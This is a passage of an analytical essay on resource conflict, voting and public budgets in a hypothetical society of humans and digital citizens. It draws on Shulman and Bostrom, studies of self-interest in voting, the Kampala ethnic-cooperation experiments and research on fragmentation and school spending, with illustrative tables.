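Prices can settle many conflicts over resources without a public vote on whether, for example, a hospital or a digital mind deserves water more. If electricity or land becomes expensive, a data centre can move to a cheaper region, and a digital citizen can run more slowly or at night. If water becomes expensive, the data centre's operator can install a cooling system that uses less of it.

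Prices do much less to settle who gets onto the grid. A region usually has only one grid, so a regulator or a public company has to decide who may connect first and whose bills will pay for new lines. Large buildings and wells usually need permits. Pollution harms people who neither bought nor sold the electricity, and the price doesn't reflect that harm unless a law requires it. Someone with no money also can't buy what he needs, however badly he needs it. If other people think he should have heating anyway, they have to argue for a transfer, in cash or in kind.

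In the example, humans who are 11 megawatts short could ask the government to reserve 40 megawatts for them, to tax digital citizens' electricity and spend the money on heating allowances, or to build another power station. Digital citizens would have reason to oppose the reservation and the tax, but they might well support the power station. Some might also support the reservation if it covered poor digital citizens, who have to bid against richer and faster minds.

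### Whether growth removes the conflict

If there were enough of everything, neither group would need to take from the other. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of a very rich future between humans and "super-beneficiaries", their term for beings far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Humans could get everything, super-beneficiaries could get everything, or super-beneficiaries could get 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

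"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" argues that giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do, and 0.01% to humans would be nearly the best outcome for both sides. Someone who wants as much total well-being as possible would lose only about 0.01% compared with giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find this division more than 90% as desirable as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be vast. If nobody knows which side will prevail, or which moral theory is right, both sides have reason to accept the compromise in advance rather than risk getting nothing.

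The argument depends on how rich the world has become. Today, 0.01% of the world's annual output would give each human less than two dollars a year. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before 0.01% of it equalled everything the world now produces. That would take about 310 years at 3% annual growth, or 35 years at 30%. Until then, humans would need a much larger share, and the two groups would be most likely to compete.

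Growth also adds more of some things than of others. A 0.01% share of the Earth's land would give humans about 15,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Montenegro, but the same share of the Sun's output would give them more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The compromise is generous to humans only if digital minds take most of their share from beyond the Earth.

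Shulman and Bostrom warn that even great wealth might not be enough if digital minds kept copying themselves and every copy could claim public support. If an economy grew by 30% a year while its digital population doubled every year, output per head would fall by 35% a year, to little more than 1% of its starting level after ten years.

Copying can cause the same trouble in a market, even without public payments. Suppose an extra copy can earn $400 for each megawatt-hour it uses, after paying for its hardware. Running another copy is profitable as long as electricity costs less than that, so copies keep bidding up the price until it reaches $400.

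| | Supply | Price per megawatt-hour | Humans get | Digital citizens get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital citizens spend $20,000 an hour | 100 MW | $280 | 29 MW | 71 MW |
| The same, with twice the supply | 200 MW | $140 | 57 MW | 143 MW |
| Unlimited copying | 100 MW | $400 | 20 MW | 80 MW |
| Unlimited copying, with twice the supply | 200 MW | $400 | 20 MW | 180 MW |

Doubling the supply solves the humans' problem if no new copies are made, but with unlimited copying, all the extra power goes to new copies and humans gain nothing. This is the worst case because it assumes that copies' earnings hold steady, when in fact copies would compete with each other for work and each would earn less as their number grew. Growth then helps humans only to the extent that new copies run out of profitable work. If copies' earnings fell to $200 per megawatt-hour, humans could just afford the 40 megawatts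 they need.

### Limits, guarantees and separate supply

One answer is to limit copying. Barth thought that any group living off a limited resource needs some control on its numbers for its way of life to last. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They argue that societies would surely restrict this, so similar restrictions on digital minds need not be discriminatory. A government could issue a fixed number of permits, or require anyone making a copy to post a bond large enough to meet the copy's needs.

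A bond would stop people from creating citizens whom the public then has to support, but it would do little about the price of electricity, since a copy that supports itself can still outbid a human. Only a cap on the number of digital citizens, or on their total electricity use, would prevent the outcomes in the last two rows of the table. A cap would also be hard to maintain if a neighbouring country had none and wanted the business.

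A second answer is to guarantee everyone a minimum. A right to electricity would keep its value when prices rose, but a cash payment that covers 40 megawatts at $100 would buy only 10 at $400. Digital citizens could have a minimum too, perhaps enough power to run slowly, or storage until they could afford to run again. But guaranteeing running time to every digital citizen would bring back the problem of copying, so it would also require a limit on their numbers.

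Digital citizens could also build solar farms in the desert and run their data centres there, so that they no longer competed with households for grid electricity. They would still compete for solar panels, copper and electricians during construction. Separation can also move a conflict instead of ending it. McGuirk and Nunn found that protected conservation land, which often excludes herds, seemed to reduce drought-related violence in the territory where it lay but increase it elsewhere in the country, and that the overall effect was more violence. If one region kept its grid for humans, its data centres might move to the next region.

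The most complete separation would give humans and digital minds their own territories, governments and budgets, with humans perhaps keeping the Earth. Barth found that groups with separate territories still compete along the border, and digital minds that outgrew their territory might want more. In any case, this would mean giving up on a shared democracy.

All these arrangements except full separation need continuing political support, and digital citizens might eventually be the majority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect humans, though they ask whether it is acceptable to design voters' preferences to secure their consent. They also point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including elderly and disabled people.

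Even digital citizens with ordinary human values could lose patience with the cost of supporting humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on a simple utilitarian view, digital minds should have all the resources once humans are no longer useful to them. Minds with ordinary human values would probably reject that, out of respect for property and law or a sense of duty to the people who created them. Still, most humans would pay a great deal to keep a small community alive, but they might refuse if it cost a trillion dollars a person.

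How long a digital majority tolerated humans could therefore depend on what else it could do with the resources. In a region with 10,000 megawatts, reserving 40 for humans would take 0.4% of the supply, and few digital citizens would have much reason to object. If the region had only 100 megawatts, the same reserve would take 40%, and some digital citizens might have to stop running. Humans would be wise to put the guarantee in the constitution while power was plentiful.

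## When does a difference in needs become a difference in votes?

A dry year can set herders against farmers even if none of them cares about politics, but it takes more steps for a difference in needs to become a difference in votes. For a digital citizen's need for electricity to decide her vote, some policy has to affect her supply, and she has to notice the effect. She then has to form an opinion on the policy, care about it more than about other issues, and find a party that offers what she wants. The evidence on these steps comes from surveys and experiments with humans, whose needs differ from each other far less than they would from those of digital minds.

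### From a need to a vote

A need gives someone a stake in a policy only if the policy changes how well they can meet that need. Everyone needs oxygen, but no party campaigns on supplying it. A digital citizen whose data centre runs on its own solar panels has little to gain or lose from a vote on the electricity grid.

Even people with a large stake in a policy can find it hard to tell whether it would help them. A cap on electricity prices would cut a digital citizen's bills this year, but it might also discourage investors from building the power station she will need in five years. In *Conspiracy Theory*, a review of a book on self-interest in politics, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that such effects depend on how strongly people respond to a change in price, which is notoriously difficult to measure. He adds that educated people may hold different opinions because they understand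 policies better, not because they have different interests. If digital citizens knew more economics than most humans, the two groups could vote differently on a price cap for that reason alone.

*How Our Life Experiences Affect Our Politics* (2011) recommends measuring the stake people think they have in a policy, as well as their circumstances. Experience can make people more aware of their stake. Gazmararian and Milner, in *Experience and Self-Interest*, argue that extreme heat and natural disasters raise support for climate policy more among people who live in vulnerable places. Likewise, a digital citizen might learn more about its stake in energy policy from a power cut than from any campaign.

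How much weight a voter gives an issue depends partly on what politicians talk about. *The Political Mobilization of Ethnic and Religious Identities in Africa* (McCauley 2014) argues that people's policy preferences change depending on whether leaders appeal to their religion or their ethnic group. A brain emulation might be a Catholic, a Kenyan and a former nurse as well as a digital citizen, and she would think of different loyalties in an election about abortion than in one about the electricity grid.

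She may also find no party that suits her. The party with the best energy policy might want to ban copying, or might be too small to win a seat. People also often take their opinions from a party they already support, so a party could create a disagreement between humans and digital citizens that their needs alone would not have caused.

A simple model shows how much these failures could matter. Suppose that at each of the five steps, the same share of the remaining citizens succeeds. Those who complete every step vote for their own group's needs, and the rest split evenly. A referendum on a single question involves only the first three steps, because voters don't need to find a party or weigh one issue against another.

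| Share for whom each step succeeds | Digital citizens voting for their needs in an election | In a referendum |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89% | 93% |
| 90% | 80% | 86% |
| 80% | 66% | 76% |
| 70% | 58% | 67% |

Even when each of the five steps from need to vote is fairly reliable, needs and votes align only loosely. The model also suggests that referendums on power or land would divide humans from digital citizens more sharply than general elections would. But it assumes that people who don't complete all five steps vote at random, when they could instead follow friends or leaders of their own kind.

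### Whether people vote for their interests

Political scientists have argued for decades about how far self-interest shapes opinion. *The American Voter*, a study of American elections in the 1950s, gave self-interest a key role in opinions on social welfare. Later researchers mostly disagreed. In a 1991 review, the political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk defined self-interest as a policy's short- or medium-term effect on the material well-being of a person and their immediate family. Most of the studies they reviewed used surveys to compare people whom a policy affected with people whom it did not, holding constant such things as education, party and ideology.

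Sears and Funk found that self-interest usually had only a weak effect on people's political opinions. For example, white parents whose children faced busing to integrated schools were hardly more opposed to busing than other white people. The exceptions came where the stakes were large, clear and certain. Californian homeowners strongly supported the 1978 property-tax cut on the state's ballot, and smokers were much more hostile than non-smokers to restrictions on smoking.

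In *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, Weeden and Kurzban (2017) replied that researchers had missed most of the effect by defining self-interest too narrowly. The researchers had counted only short-term financial interests, dismissed differences between demographic groups as impossible to interpret, and treated the interests of a person's group as separate from the person's own. In an essay for ProSocial World, Weeden and Kurzban used a large, representative American survey to test the claim that unemployed people do not rally behind policies that would help them. Roughly three quarters of the unemployed thought the government should be responsible for giving unemployed people a decent standard of living, compared with less than half of full-time workers. Over half of the unemployed wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with about a quarter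 of full-time workers.

Caplan objects to these comparisons because they are simple. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, he says he would change his mind if adding standard controls such as ideology shrank the effects of self-interest by less than 25%, and if the controls themselves had small effects.

That test is fair only if self-interest doesn't shape ideology. If people who already lean left are more likely to lose their jobs, ideology explains part of the gap and a researcher should control for it. But if losing a job moves people to the left, controlling for ideology also removes some of the effect of self-interest. A digital citizen might come to believe in abundant energy as a principle because she runs on electricity. A researcher who controlled for that belief could wrongly conclude that her needs hardly affected her vote.

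I think the simple gap is the more useful number for judging whether humans and digital citizens would end up on opposite sides. A digital minority that keeps losing votes on electricity loses them whether its members vote from need or from principle. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since building another power station would do little to settle a conflict of principles.

The two camps are also partly measuring different things. Suppose 5% of adults are unemployed, and 75% of them favour a policy that 45% of other people favour. The gap is 30 percentage points, but the correlation between being unemployed and favouring the policy is only 0.13. Unemployment therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in opinion across the electorate, because so few people are unemployed. If the same gap separated 40 digital citizens from 60 humans, whether a citizen was digital or human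 would account for about 9% of the variation.

A gap of 30 points would still leave many people voting with the other group's majority. If 75% of those digital citizens and 45% of the humans voted to give a data centre more power, the proposal would pass by 57 votes to 43, and 27 of the 57 votes in favour would come from humans. In the model above, a gap that size appears when each of the first three steps succeeds for about two thirds of people. If the last two steps also succeeded for about two thirds, each group would split only 57 to 43 in a general election.

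Unemployment may be too mild a comparison, however. Workers know they could lose their own jobs, which Weeden and Kurzban count as a reason for them to support unemployment benefits. A human has no similar reason to insure herself against needing chips to think, unless she expects to become a brain emulation.

Experiments avoid some of the problems with controls. In *Carving Out*, Haselswerdt (2020) used the exemptions that politicians often write into policies to protect people above or below a certain age. Older Americans who oppose cuts to Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, may be protecting themselves or may feel loyal to older people in general. An exemption separates the two motives because older people who are exempt lose nothing from the cuts. Haselswerdt found that self-interest affected the opinions of these exempt older people.

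A government could use the same device on digital citizens. If it limited the electricity that new data centres could use but exempted the existing ones, digital citizens who were already running might accept the limit. The vote would then divide digital citizens among themselves, because the limit would mainly burden newcomers.

Self-interest also competes with party loyalty. *Concentrated Burdens* (de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson, 2019) used national survey data to show that Americans' finances, their distance from a proposed clinic and their party all affected their opinions on treatment for opioid addiction. So in a party with many human and digital members, each group might sometimes vote with the other against its own interests.

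### A vote on one's own power supply

A proposal to disconnect a running data centre would probably be among the votes that most divide humans from digital citizens, because it would meet all three of Sears and Funk's conditions for the digital citizens inside. They would no longer be able to do anything, they would know exactly which policy was responsible, and the loss would come on a fixed date. Few human voters face a ballot question like that. Backups would lower the stakes if the pause were short and somebody guaranteed to restart the digital citizens, but a guarantee that depended on the next election would offer little protection.

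The conflict is less stark in a vote on new power capacity. If 100 new megawatts can go to either a hospital or a data centre, digital citizens who already have secure power elsewhere might gain only slightly faster or cheaper processing from the data centre. Those with short leases on old chips would gain much more. Operators might also find power in another region, so the loss from a "no" vote is uncertain.

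Humans would be even more divided in that vote. A hospital matters enormously to someone who needs an operation this year, but a healthy thirty-year-old has only a small chance of needing it. Heating that fails in January is a clearer threat, but mainly to people with badly insulated homes or little money. Humans could therefore split while nearly all digital citizens voted the same way. If 36 of 40 digital citizens supported the data centre, it would need only 15 of 60 human votes to win.

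Most political questions have less to do with anyone's survival than this. Kurzban himself says in *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think* (Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine) that self-interest may have no effect on issues remote from everyday concerns. A digital citizen's need for electricity would be a poor guide to her vote on school uniforms or a fishing treaty.

### Whether ethnic groups want different policies

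Unemployed people and homeowners seldom see themselves as groups with a common identity. Ethnic groups are a closer parallel to humans and digital minds in this respect, because their members often share a name, leaders and a sense of who belongs. Researchers have long observed that ethnically diverse places tend to have worse public services, and one explanation is that the groups want different things from the government.

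Lieberman and McClendon (2013), in *The Ethnicity–Policy Preference Link in Sub-Saharan Africa*, tested that explanation with survey data from 18 countries. In most of them, members of different ethnic groups had different policy preferences, which differences in individual income and education did not fully explain. Disagreement was more persistent between groups that mattered in national politics, and where some groups were much richer than others. Lieberman and McClendon suggest that people use their ethnic group as a shortcut for judging a policy, by considering what it would do for people like them.

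Both conditions could easily hold for humans and digital citizens. The law would have to define who counts as a digital citizen, if only to settle how many votes a set of copies gets, so the category would be politically important from the start. Humans could be much richer than digital citizens if copying drove digital wages down to the cost of electricity, or much poorer if digital workers took most of the well-paid jobs. But the survey evidence is a correlation, so we can't conclude that narrowing the wealth gap would bring the groups' opinions closer together.

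### The Kampala experiments

Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007) examined the same explanation in *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* and found little support for it. They recruited 300 residents at random from a poor, ethnically mixed part of Kampala, Uganda, where rubbish collection, drains and security depended almost entirely on residents' contributions. They compared several possible reasons why members of one ethnic group might cooperate better with each other than with outsiders.

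They began by asking residents whether drainage, rubbish collection or security should come first, and how the community should provide them. Opinions varied a good deal, but hardly at all by ethnic group. Only four of 54 comparisons between a smaller group and the largest one, the Baganda, showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about five at the loosest threshold the study used.

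Those four differences also disappeared once Habyarimana and colleagues took account of where people lived. The researchers suggest that a group might seem unusually concerned about drains because many of its members live on low ground. This suggests that people's material situation affected their priorities in Kampala, and that ethnicity did not predict those priorities because neighbours from different groups faced the same floods. Humans and digital citizens, however, would have different needs even if they lived on the same street.

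The survey could have missed real differences. Only 185 people answered the question about priorities, and the margin of error for some of the smaller groups was 40 percentage points or more in each direction. The questions also covered issues that residents generally cared about, and Habyarimana and colleagues acknowledge that these were not necessarily the most divisive. That may partly explain why Lieberman and McClendon, who looked at more policies and at whole countries, found differences that the Kampala survey did not.

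The residents then played games for real money. In one, each player received ten 100-shilling coins, together worth about a day's average income, and could share them with two strangers whose pictures appeared on a screen. When the strangers could not see who was giving, players kept 540 shillings on average and gave each stranger 230. They showed no sign of favouring their own ethnic group, so they did not seem to care more about its welfare.

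When the strangers could see the giver, the more selfish players (the 40% who always kept one of the two coins in another version of the game) changed their behaviour. They gave between 23 and 52 shillings more to someone from their own group or region than to an outsider, depending on how the researchers defined the group. Habyarimana and colleagues infer that these players were following a norm, and that they expected their own people, but not others, to disapprove of selfishness.

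Members of the same group were not clearly better at working together. When pairs tried to solve a jigsaw puzzle by talking over a partition, 48% of same-group pairs succeeded, compared with 38% of mixed pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. Members of the same group did seem better at finding each other, which makes it easier to punish people who don't contribute. The researchers gave 148 residents 24 hours to find a stranger, with only a photograph, a name and a district. Of those looking for someone from their own group, 43% succeeded, compared with 28% of those looking for someone from another group.

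A final game was closer to the problem of paying for a drain. Two players each had 1,000 shillings, which they could keep or put into a common project. The project increased contributions by half and divided the total equally between the players. If both contributed, each finished with 1,500 shillings, but a player who kept the money while the other contributed finished with 1,750 and left the other with 750. Players were 18 percentage points more likely to contribute when they believed their partner was from their own group. When the researchers added a third player who could pay to punish the others, this difference disappeared and overall cooperation rose from 56% to 62%.

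That last result does not fully fit the explanation. If people mainly feared punishment from their own group, a visible punisher should have made group membership matter more, at least when everyone came from the same group. The punishers did behave as expected. When all three people belonged to one group, 58% of the punishers who had not been selfish in the earlier game punished a player who kept the money, compared with 35% when the three did not all belong to one group.

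### What Kampala implies for the argument from needs

The poor record of public services in ethnically diverse places is not good evidence that different needs cause political failure. In the Kampala experiments, residents failed to cooperate across ethnic lines although they wanted much the same services. This weakens the argument that a society of humans and digital minds must do worse still because they differ much more. The experiments do not show that different needs are harmless either, because the groups hardly differed in their needs.

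They also suggest that plentiful electricity would not be enough to make humans and digital citizens cooperate. Both might want a flood barrier, humans to protect their homes and digital citizens to protect their servers, and still fail to pay for it because neither trusted the other to contribute. Digital citizens could be especially hard to hold to account if they could move to another country in seconds or leave a copy to take the blame. Reliable public records of who had paid would help. Habyarimana and colleagues recommend repeated contact and a free flow of information between groups, and think segregation is unnecessary. Separate power supplies or territories could even do harm by removing the everyday contact that might build norms of cooperation.

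Such norms may be easier to change than hostility. *Ethnic Identity, Collective Action and Conflict*, the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's summary of the Kampala project, makes this point about ethnic groups. It would presumably hold for digital citizens too, unless developers had built hostility into them.

### Where the human evidence stops

All these studies compare humans with other humans. A Muganda and a Munyankole in Kampala need the same food, clean water and doctors, and so do an employed and an unemployed American. Their differences of opinion may be a poor guide to how voters would differ if one lived on food and the other on electricity. The studies probably understate how much those two voters would disagree in a vote about survival.

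Much of what we know about human interests may not apply to digital minds. Weeden and Kurzban explain opinions on abortion and marijuana, as well as on taxes, by goals that evolution gave humans, such as eating, finding shelter, gaining status, attracting mates and raising children. A brain emulation might keep most of these goals, including those it could no longer act on. An AI system built from scratch might have none of them, and then nobody could predict its politics from human surveys.

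Family ties would bring the two groups' votes closer together. Both sides of the dispute over self-interest count the interests of a person's family as part of that person's self-interest. A brain emulation with human children would have a reason to vote for hospitals and farmland, and her children would have a reason to vote for her electricity. Developers could also make digital minds that cared about human needs as much as their own. Many of these minds would vote for the hospital even though they recognized the conflict over the grid.

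Copying could make digital citizens vote more uniformly than any human group. In surveys of humans, some members of every group misjudge their interests or care more about something else, so the group doesn't vote uniformly. A thousand recent copies of the same mind would have the same memories and much the same judgement, so if a policy threatened their power supply, either nearly all of them would notice or nearly all would miss it.

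## Would public budgets set humans against digital citizens?

A group whose members vote almost alike can gain a great deal from a government's annual budget. No government has had to budget for digital citizens, so the evidence comes from a formal model of how voters choose public services, the financial accounts of American cities and counties, and studies of older voters and schools.

Some spending would mainly serve one group. Humans use hospitals, food support and most pension spending. Digital citizens would want public compute for minds that can't pay for their own, archives for minds that aren't running, and a guarantee that somebody will restore them from a backup after a failure. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society could also archive copies of early AI systems and compensate them later, once it was safe, for restrictions it had placed on them. All this would compete with human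 programmes such as health, pensions and other social protection, which take up more than half of government spending in the European Union.

Everyone relies on courts, defence and the electricity grid, but humans and digital citizens could want different things from each. A hospital needs uninterrupted power, while a digital citizen with a saved copy might accept short power cuts in return for cheaper electricity. Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may need something like child protection services, because an owner could secretly imprison or mistreat one inside a private computer. They also point out that an invader who massacres a human population destroys the country's economic production, whereas one who hacks or replaces a digital population can take over both the hardware and the production. Digital citizens might therefore want more of the defence budget spent on cybersecurity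 and less on tanks.

### Choosing the size of a service, then its type

Alesina, Baqir and Easterly (1999), in *Public Goods and Ethnic Divisions*, model this kind of disagreement. In their model, voters decide by majority how much to spend on a public service, and then vote on what type of service it should be. Everyone has the same income and pays the same tax. A voter's well-being is

*U* = *g*^α (1 − *l*) + *c*

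where *g* is the amount of the service, *l* is the distance between the type this voter wants most and the type the government provides, and *c* is the money the voter has left after tax. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of the service is worth less than the one before.

The types lie along a line, so the second vote goes to the type that the median voter prefers, the voter with half the electorate on either side. Voters can foresee this when they decide how much to spend. Each of them wants to keep spending until another unit of the service is worth no more than the tax that pays for it, which happens at [α(1 − *l*)]^(1/(1 − α)). Voters who are far from the winning type therefore want to spend less. The median of these preferred amounts wins the first vote, and the government spends

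*g* = [α(1 − *m*)]^(1/(1 − α))

where *m* is the median distance from the winning type. Spending falls as *m* rises.

Suppose a health service could provide anything from only human medicine (0) to only hardware repair (1). If α is one half, spending is proportional to (1 − *m*)².

| 100 voters | Winning type | Median distance | Spending, compared with full funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 humans at 0, 40 digital citizens at 1 | Only human medicine | 0 | 100% |
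| Five groups of 20, evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | Half and half | 0.25 | 56% |
| 45 humans at 0, 45 digital citizens at 1, 10 voters halfway | Half and half | 0.5 | 25% |

Spending shrinks when voters want many different types of public service, because most of them expect to get one that only partly suits them. It shrinks even more when a few voters in the middle, perhaps humans with emulated relatives, hold the deciding votes between two large blocs. Both blocs would rather keep their money than pay for a compromise.

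This problem does not arise when 60 of the 100 voters are humans who all want the same service. More than half the voters get exactly what they want, so the median distance is zero and human medicine receives full funding. The 40 digital citizens pay 40% of the cost and get nothing for it. If they later grew to 51 of the 100 voters, the same formula would move all the money from hospitals to repair centres. A clean split between humans and digital citizens would therefore threaten the minority's services more than it would threaten the size of the budget.

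Real budgets seldom change so abruptly, partly because governments fund many services at once and politicians trade votes. Alesina and colleagues expect such trading to increase spending on programmes for particular groups. Human representatives might vote for public servers if digital representatives voted for hospitals. Total spending could then rise while the share going to roads, sewers and other common services fell.

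### What American cities spent

To test this, Alesina and colleagues measured each place's ethnic fragmentation as the chance that two randomly chosen residents belonged to different groups. The index is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each group's share of the population. Among American cities in 1990, it ranged from 0.014 in Gloucester, Massachusetts, to 0.73 in Carson, California. A city with 60% humans and 40% digital citizens would score 0.48.

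The study compared 1,020 cities, holding constant income, population, education, inequality and the share of older residents. Moving from 0 to 1 on the index was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the share of spending on roads, and about the same in the share for sewers and rubbish collection. Those shares averaged 11% and 13%. At a score of 0.48, each would be about 4 points lower than in a city with only one group. Education's share also fell between 0 and 1, by about 17 points across 304 metropolitan areas and 10 points across 1,386 counties.

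Total spending rose with fragmentation, as vote-trading would predict. In the cities, an increase in fragmentation from 0 to 1 was associated with about $320 more spending per person, compared with an average of $876. Local taxes rose by less than half as much, and Alesina and colleagues conclude that borrowing and money from higher levels of government covered the rest. Health also took a larger share of spending in more fragmented places, which they could not explain. That result is a reason not to assume that a divided electorate would cut hospitals first.

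The main results came from cities with a white majority and minorities of different sizes. These results fit the model poorly, because a majority that agreed on what it wanted would have funded its own services in full. But Alesina and colleagues also suggest that people value a service less when another group uses it too. In 1978, voters in Prince George's County, Maryland, capped the property tax, which was the main source of money for schools. Many middle-class black families had moved in by then, but white residents were still the majority.

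If humans felt the same way about digital citizens, funding for hospitals would be fairly safe, since digital citizens would not use them, but funding for courts and the grid would be more at risk. This is a guess from one country's racial politics, and the statistical evidence is not very firm. When Alesina and colleagues followed counties from 1960 to 1990 and controlled for each county's lasting characteristics, the link between fragmentation and the shares of spending that went to schools and roads disappeared once they added their other controls. They argue that fragmentation changed little over those years and that two years of data are too few for such a demanding test. Still, the differences between cities may partly reflect something other than ethnic division.

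### A basic income for minds with different costs

Many people have proposed a universal basic income in case AI takes large numbers of human jobs. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital citizens could claim it too and kept copying themselves, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live on and keep falling towards what a digital mind needs.

Suppose a government has 200 units of money to hand out each year. There are 100 humans, who each need 1 unit to survive, and *D* digital citizens, who each need 0.01. If the government pays everyone equally, each citizen gets 200/(100 + *D*) units. With no digital citizens, each human gets 2 units. With 100 digital citizens, the payment is 1 unit, just enough for a human. With 19,900, it is 0.01, just enough for a digital citizen. If the digital population doubled every year, it would grow from 100 to 19,900 in less than eight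 years.

Other rules would divide the same 200 units differently. The table shows what each human and each digital citizen would receive, as a multiple of what they need to survive.

| Rule | 100 digital citizens | 1,900 | 10,000 | 19,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment | Human 1, digital 100 | Human 0.1, digital 10 | Human 0.02, digital 2 | Human 0.01, digital 1 |
| Equal benefit for each person | Both 1.98 | Both 1.68 | Both 1 | Both 0.67 |
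| Cheapest lives first | Human 1.99, digital 1 | Human 1.81, digital 1 | Both 1 | Human 0.01, digital 1 |
| Separate funds (150 for humans, 50 for digital citizens) | Human 1.5, digital 50 | Human 1.5, digital 2.6 | Human 1.5, digital 0.5 | Human 1.5, digital 0.25 |

Humans could fairly object that an equal payment ignores need. With 1,900 digital citizens, each payment would be a tenth of what a human needs to live and ten times what a digital citizen needs.

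Equal benefit avoids this by giving each human 100 times as much money as a digital citizen. A digital citizen who paid the same taxes might resent that, especially if he could use extra money to think faster. Bostrom and Shulman offer a partial answer, which is that two beings with the same moral status can deserve different treatment if their interests differ, so paying more to someone with greater needs isn't necessarily discrimination. But the government would have to decide what running speed to fund, because a digital citizen who ran twice as fast would need roughly twice the money.

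Shulman and Bostrom have in mind a harsher version of equal benefit, in which a year of life counts the same whoever lives it. The money then goes first to whoever can live most cheaply, so money that could give a human another day gives a digital mind another year instead. The obvious objection is that this would let humans die whenever there were enough cheaper lives to support.

Separate funds would protect humans no matter how many copies digital citizens made of themselves. But beyond 5,000 digital citizens, the digital fund could not keep all of them running, while humans still received 50% more than they needed. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds of equal moral status would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. One might answer that people owe more to members of their own community, just as states give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners.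 Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could belong to the community too, as advisers, administrators or factory workers.

The size of each fund would also be an issue in every election. A government could avoid that by giving humans property instead of an annual payment. Bostrom and Shulman think there is a plausible case, though not their strongest, for letting today's humanity control a significant share, such as 10%, of all accessible natural resources and wealth.

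A vote between equal payment and equal benefit would set every self-interested human against every self-interested digital citizen who depended on the money. Digital citizens do better under equal payment at any population size, and humans do better under equal benefit. With these numbers, digital citizens also become the majority just as the equal payment drops below what a human needs. Limits on copying digital minds would delay that point.

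### Older voters and schools

The closest test of this on real budgets comes from differences between age groups, since retired people need healthcare and pensions while children need schools. The economist James Poterba compared 48 American states between 1961 and 1991, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. When the share of people over 65 rose from 10.8% to 13%, school spending per child fell by nearly 5%. Spending on other programmes tended to rise, so older voters did not seem to oppose public spending in general. But once Poterba accounted for the share of people living in urban areas, the estimated fall in school spending shrank by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.

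Later studies mostly found weaker effects. Ladd and Murray (2001), in *Intergenerational conflict reconsidered*, followed counties over time and could not distinguish the direct effect of older households from zero. Harris, Evans and Schwab (2001), in *Education Spending in an Aging America*, found only a modest negative effect in school districts, though a growing older population tended to reduce spending by states. Their results fit the idea that older homeowners accept local school taxes because good local schools raise the value of their houses, while state spending on other districts' schools does not. Digital citizens might similarly accept spending on human health if they owned businesses with human customers.

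Votes on schools have divided people by age more clearly than budgets have. *Suburbanization, Demographic Change and the Consequences for School Finance* (Figlio and Fletcher, 2010) reviews a study of six Florida counties in which precincts with more voters over 55 gave less support to borrowing for schools. In surveys of individual voters in California, older people were also less likely to support such borrowing. But older voters are a minority almost everywhere, so they can disagree with younger people without changing the budget much. Digital citizens who made up 40% of an electorate would have more influence.

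Figlio and Fletcher studied the suburbs of 20 cities in the Northeast and Midwest, where many young families settled after the Second World War and grew old. In 1970, suburbs with a higher median age had more money per pupil. As residents aged further, spending fell, and it fell most where the older residents differed ethnically from the young families moving in. Other research they review finds that counties spend more on schools when their older residents have lived there for a long time than when many have recently arrived. If digital citizens behaved similarly, those who had worked alongside humans for decades would be more willing to pay for hospitals than a large group of newcomers would be.

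An ageing population doesn't necessarily spend less on each child, either. Kurban, Gallagher and Persky (2015), in *Demographic changes and education expenditures*, point out that earlier studies did not take into account the way the American population aged. In Poterba's estimates, a larger share of children reduced spending per child almost in proportion, so a smaller share should raise it. Suppose that people over 65 grow from 12% to 15% of the population while schoolchildren shrink from 20% to 17%. His figures imply that spending per child would fall by about 6% because there are more older voters and rise by about 18% because there are fewer children, a net gain of roughly 10%. *Aging population and education finance* also disputes that longer lives must reduce support for schools over time, even if places with more old people spend less today.

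The number of people who share a budget may therefore matter more than how they vote. If a government fixed its spending on public compute and the digital population doubled, each digital citizen would get half as much, even with no human opposition. A shrinking group can also become more expensive to serve per person. Clemens (2026) estimates that a 10% fall in school enrolment raises the cost per pupil four times as much as a 10% rise lowers it. Hospitals also have buildings and staff that they can't easily cut, so if the human population shrank, the cost per patient might rise while the share of voters who needed hospitals fell.

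Turnout can also shift a budget. In *Voter Turnout and Intergenerational Redistribution*, Klien and Melki found that education spending in Austrian municipalities fell when lower turnout mainly left older people over-represented among voters, but rose when lower turnout left richer people more over-represented than older people. Digital citizens might vote at higher rates than humans, since voting could take them a fraction of a second. If 95% of 40 digital citizens voted and only 60% of 60 humans did, the digital minority would outvote the humans by 38 to 36.

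The comparison with conflicts between old and young people probably understates how severe this conflict would be. Old people were once children and young people expect to need a pension, but few humans would expect to need a server to run on.

Some places have eased the conflict between old and young by letting older residents pay less for schools. Banzhaf, Mickey and colleagues report in *Age-Based Property Tax Exemptions in Georgia* that many local governments reduce older citizens' property taxes, especially the part that pays for schools, and that these exemptions have spread steadily in Georgia. In *Age-Based Property Tax Exemptions*, Banzhaf and Mickey estimate that the exemptions increased the number of older homeowners, partly by affecting where people chose to live. A town that excused digital citizens from paying for hospitals might likewise attract more of them and have fewer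 taxpayers to support its human patients.

### Taxing compute

Humans and digital citizens could also disagree about whom to tax. A tax on food would fall almost entirely on humans, while a tax on compute would burden digital citizens most. Governments have so far often given data centres tax breaks, but that could change if AI reduced wages, because taxes on wages now provide much of government revenue.

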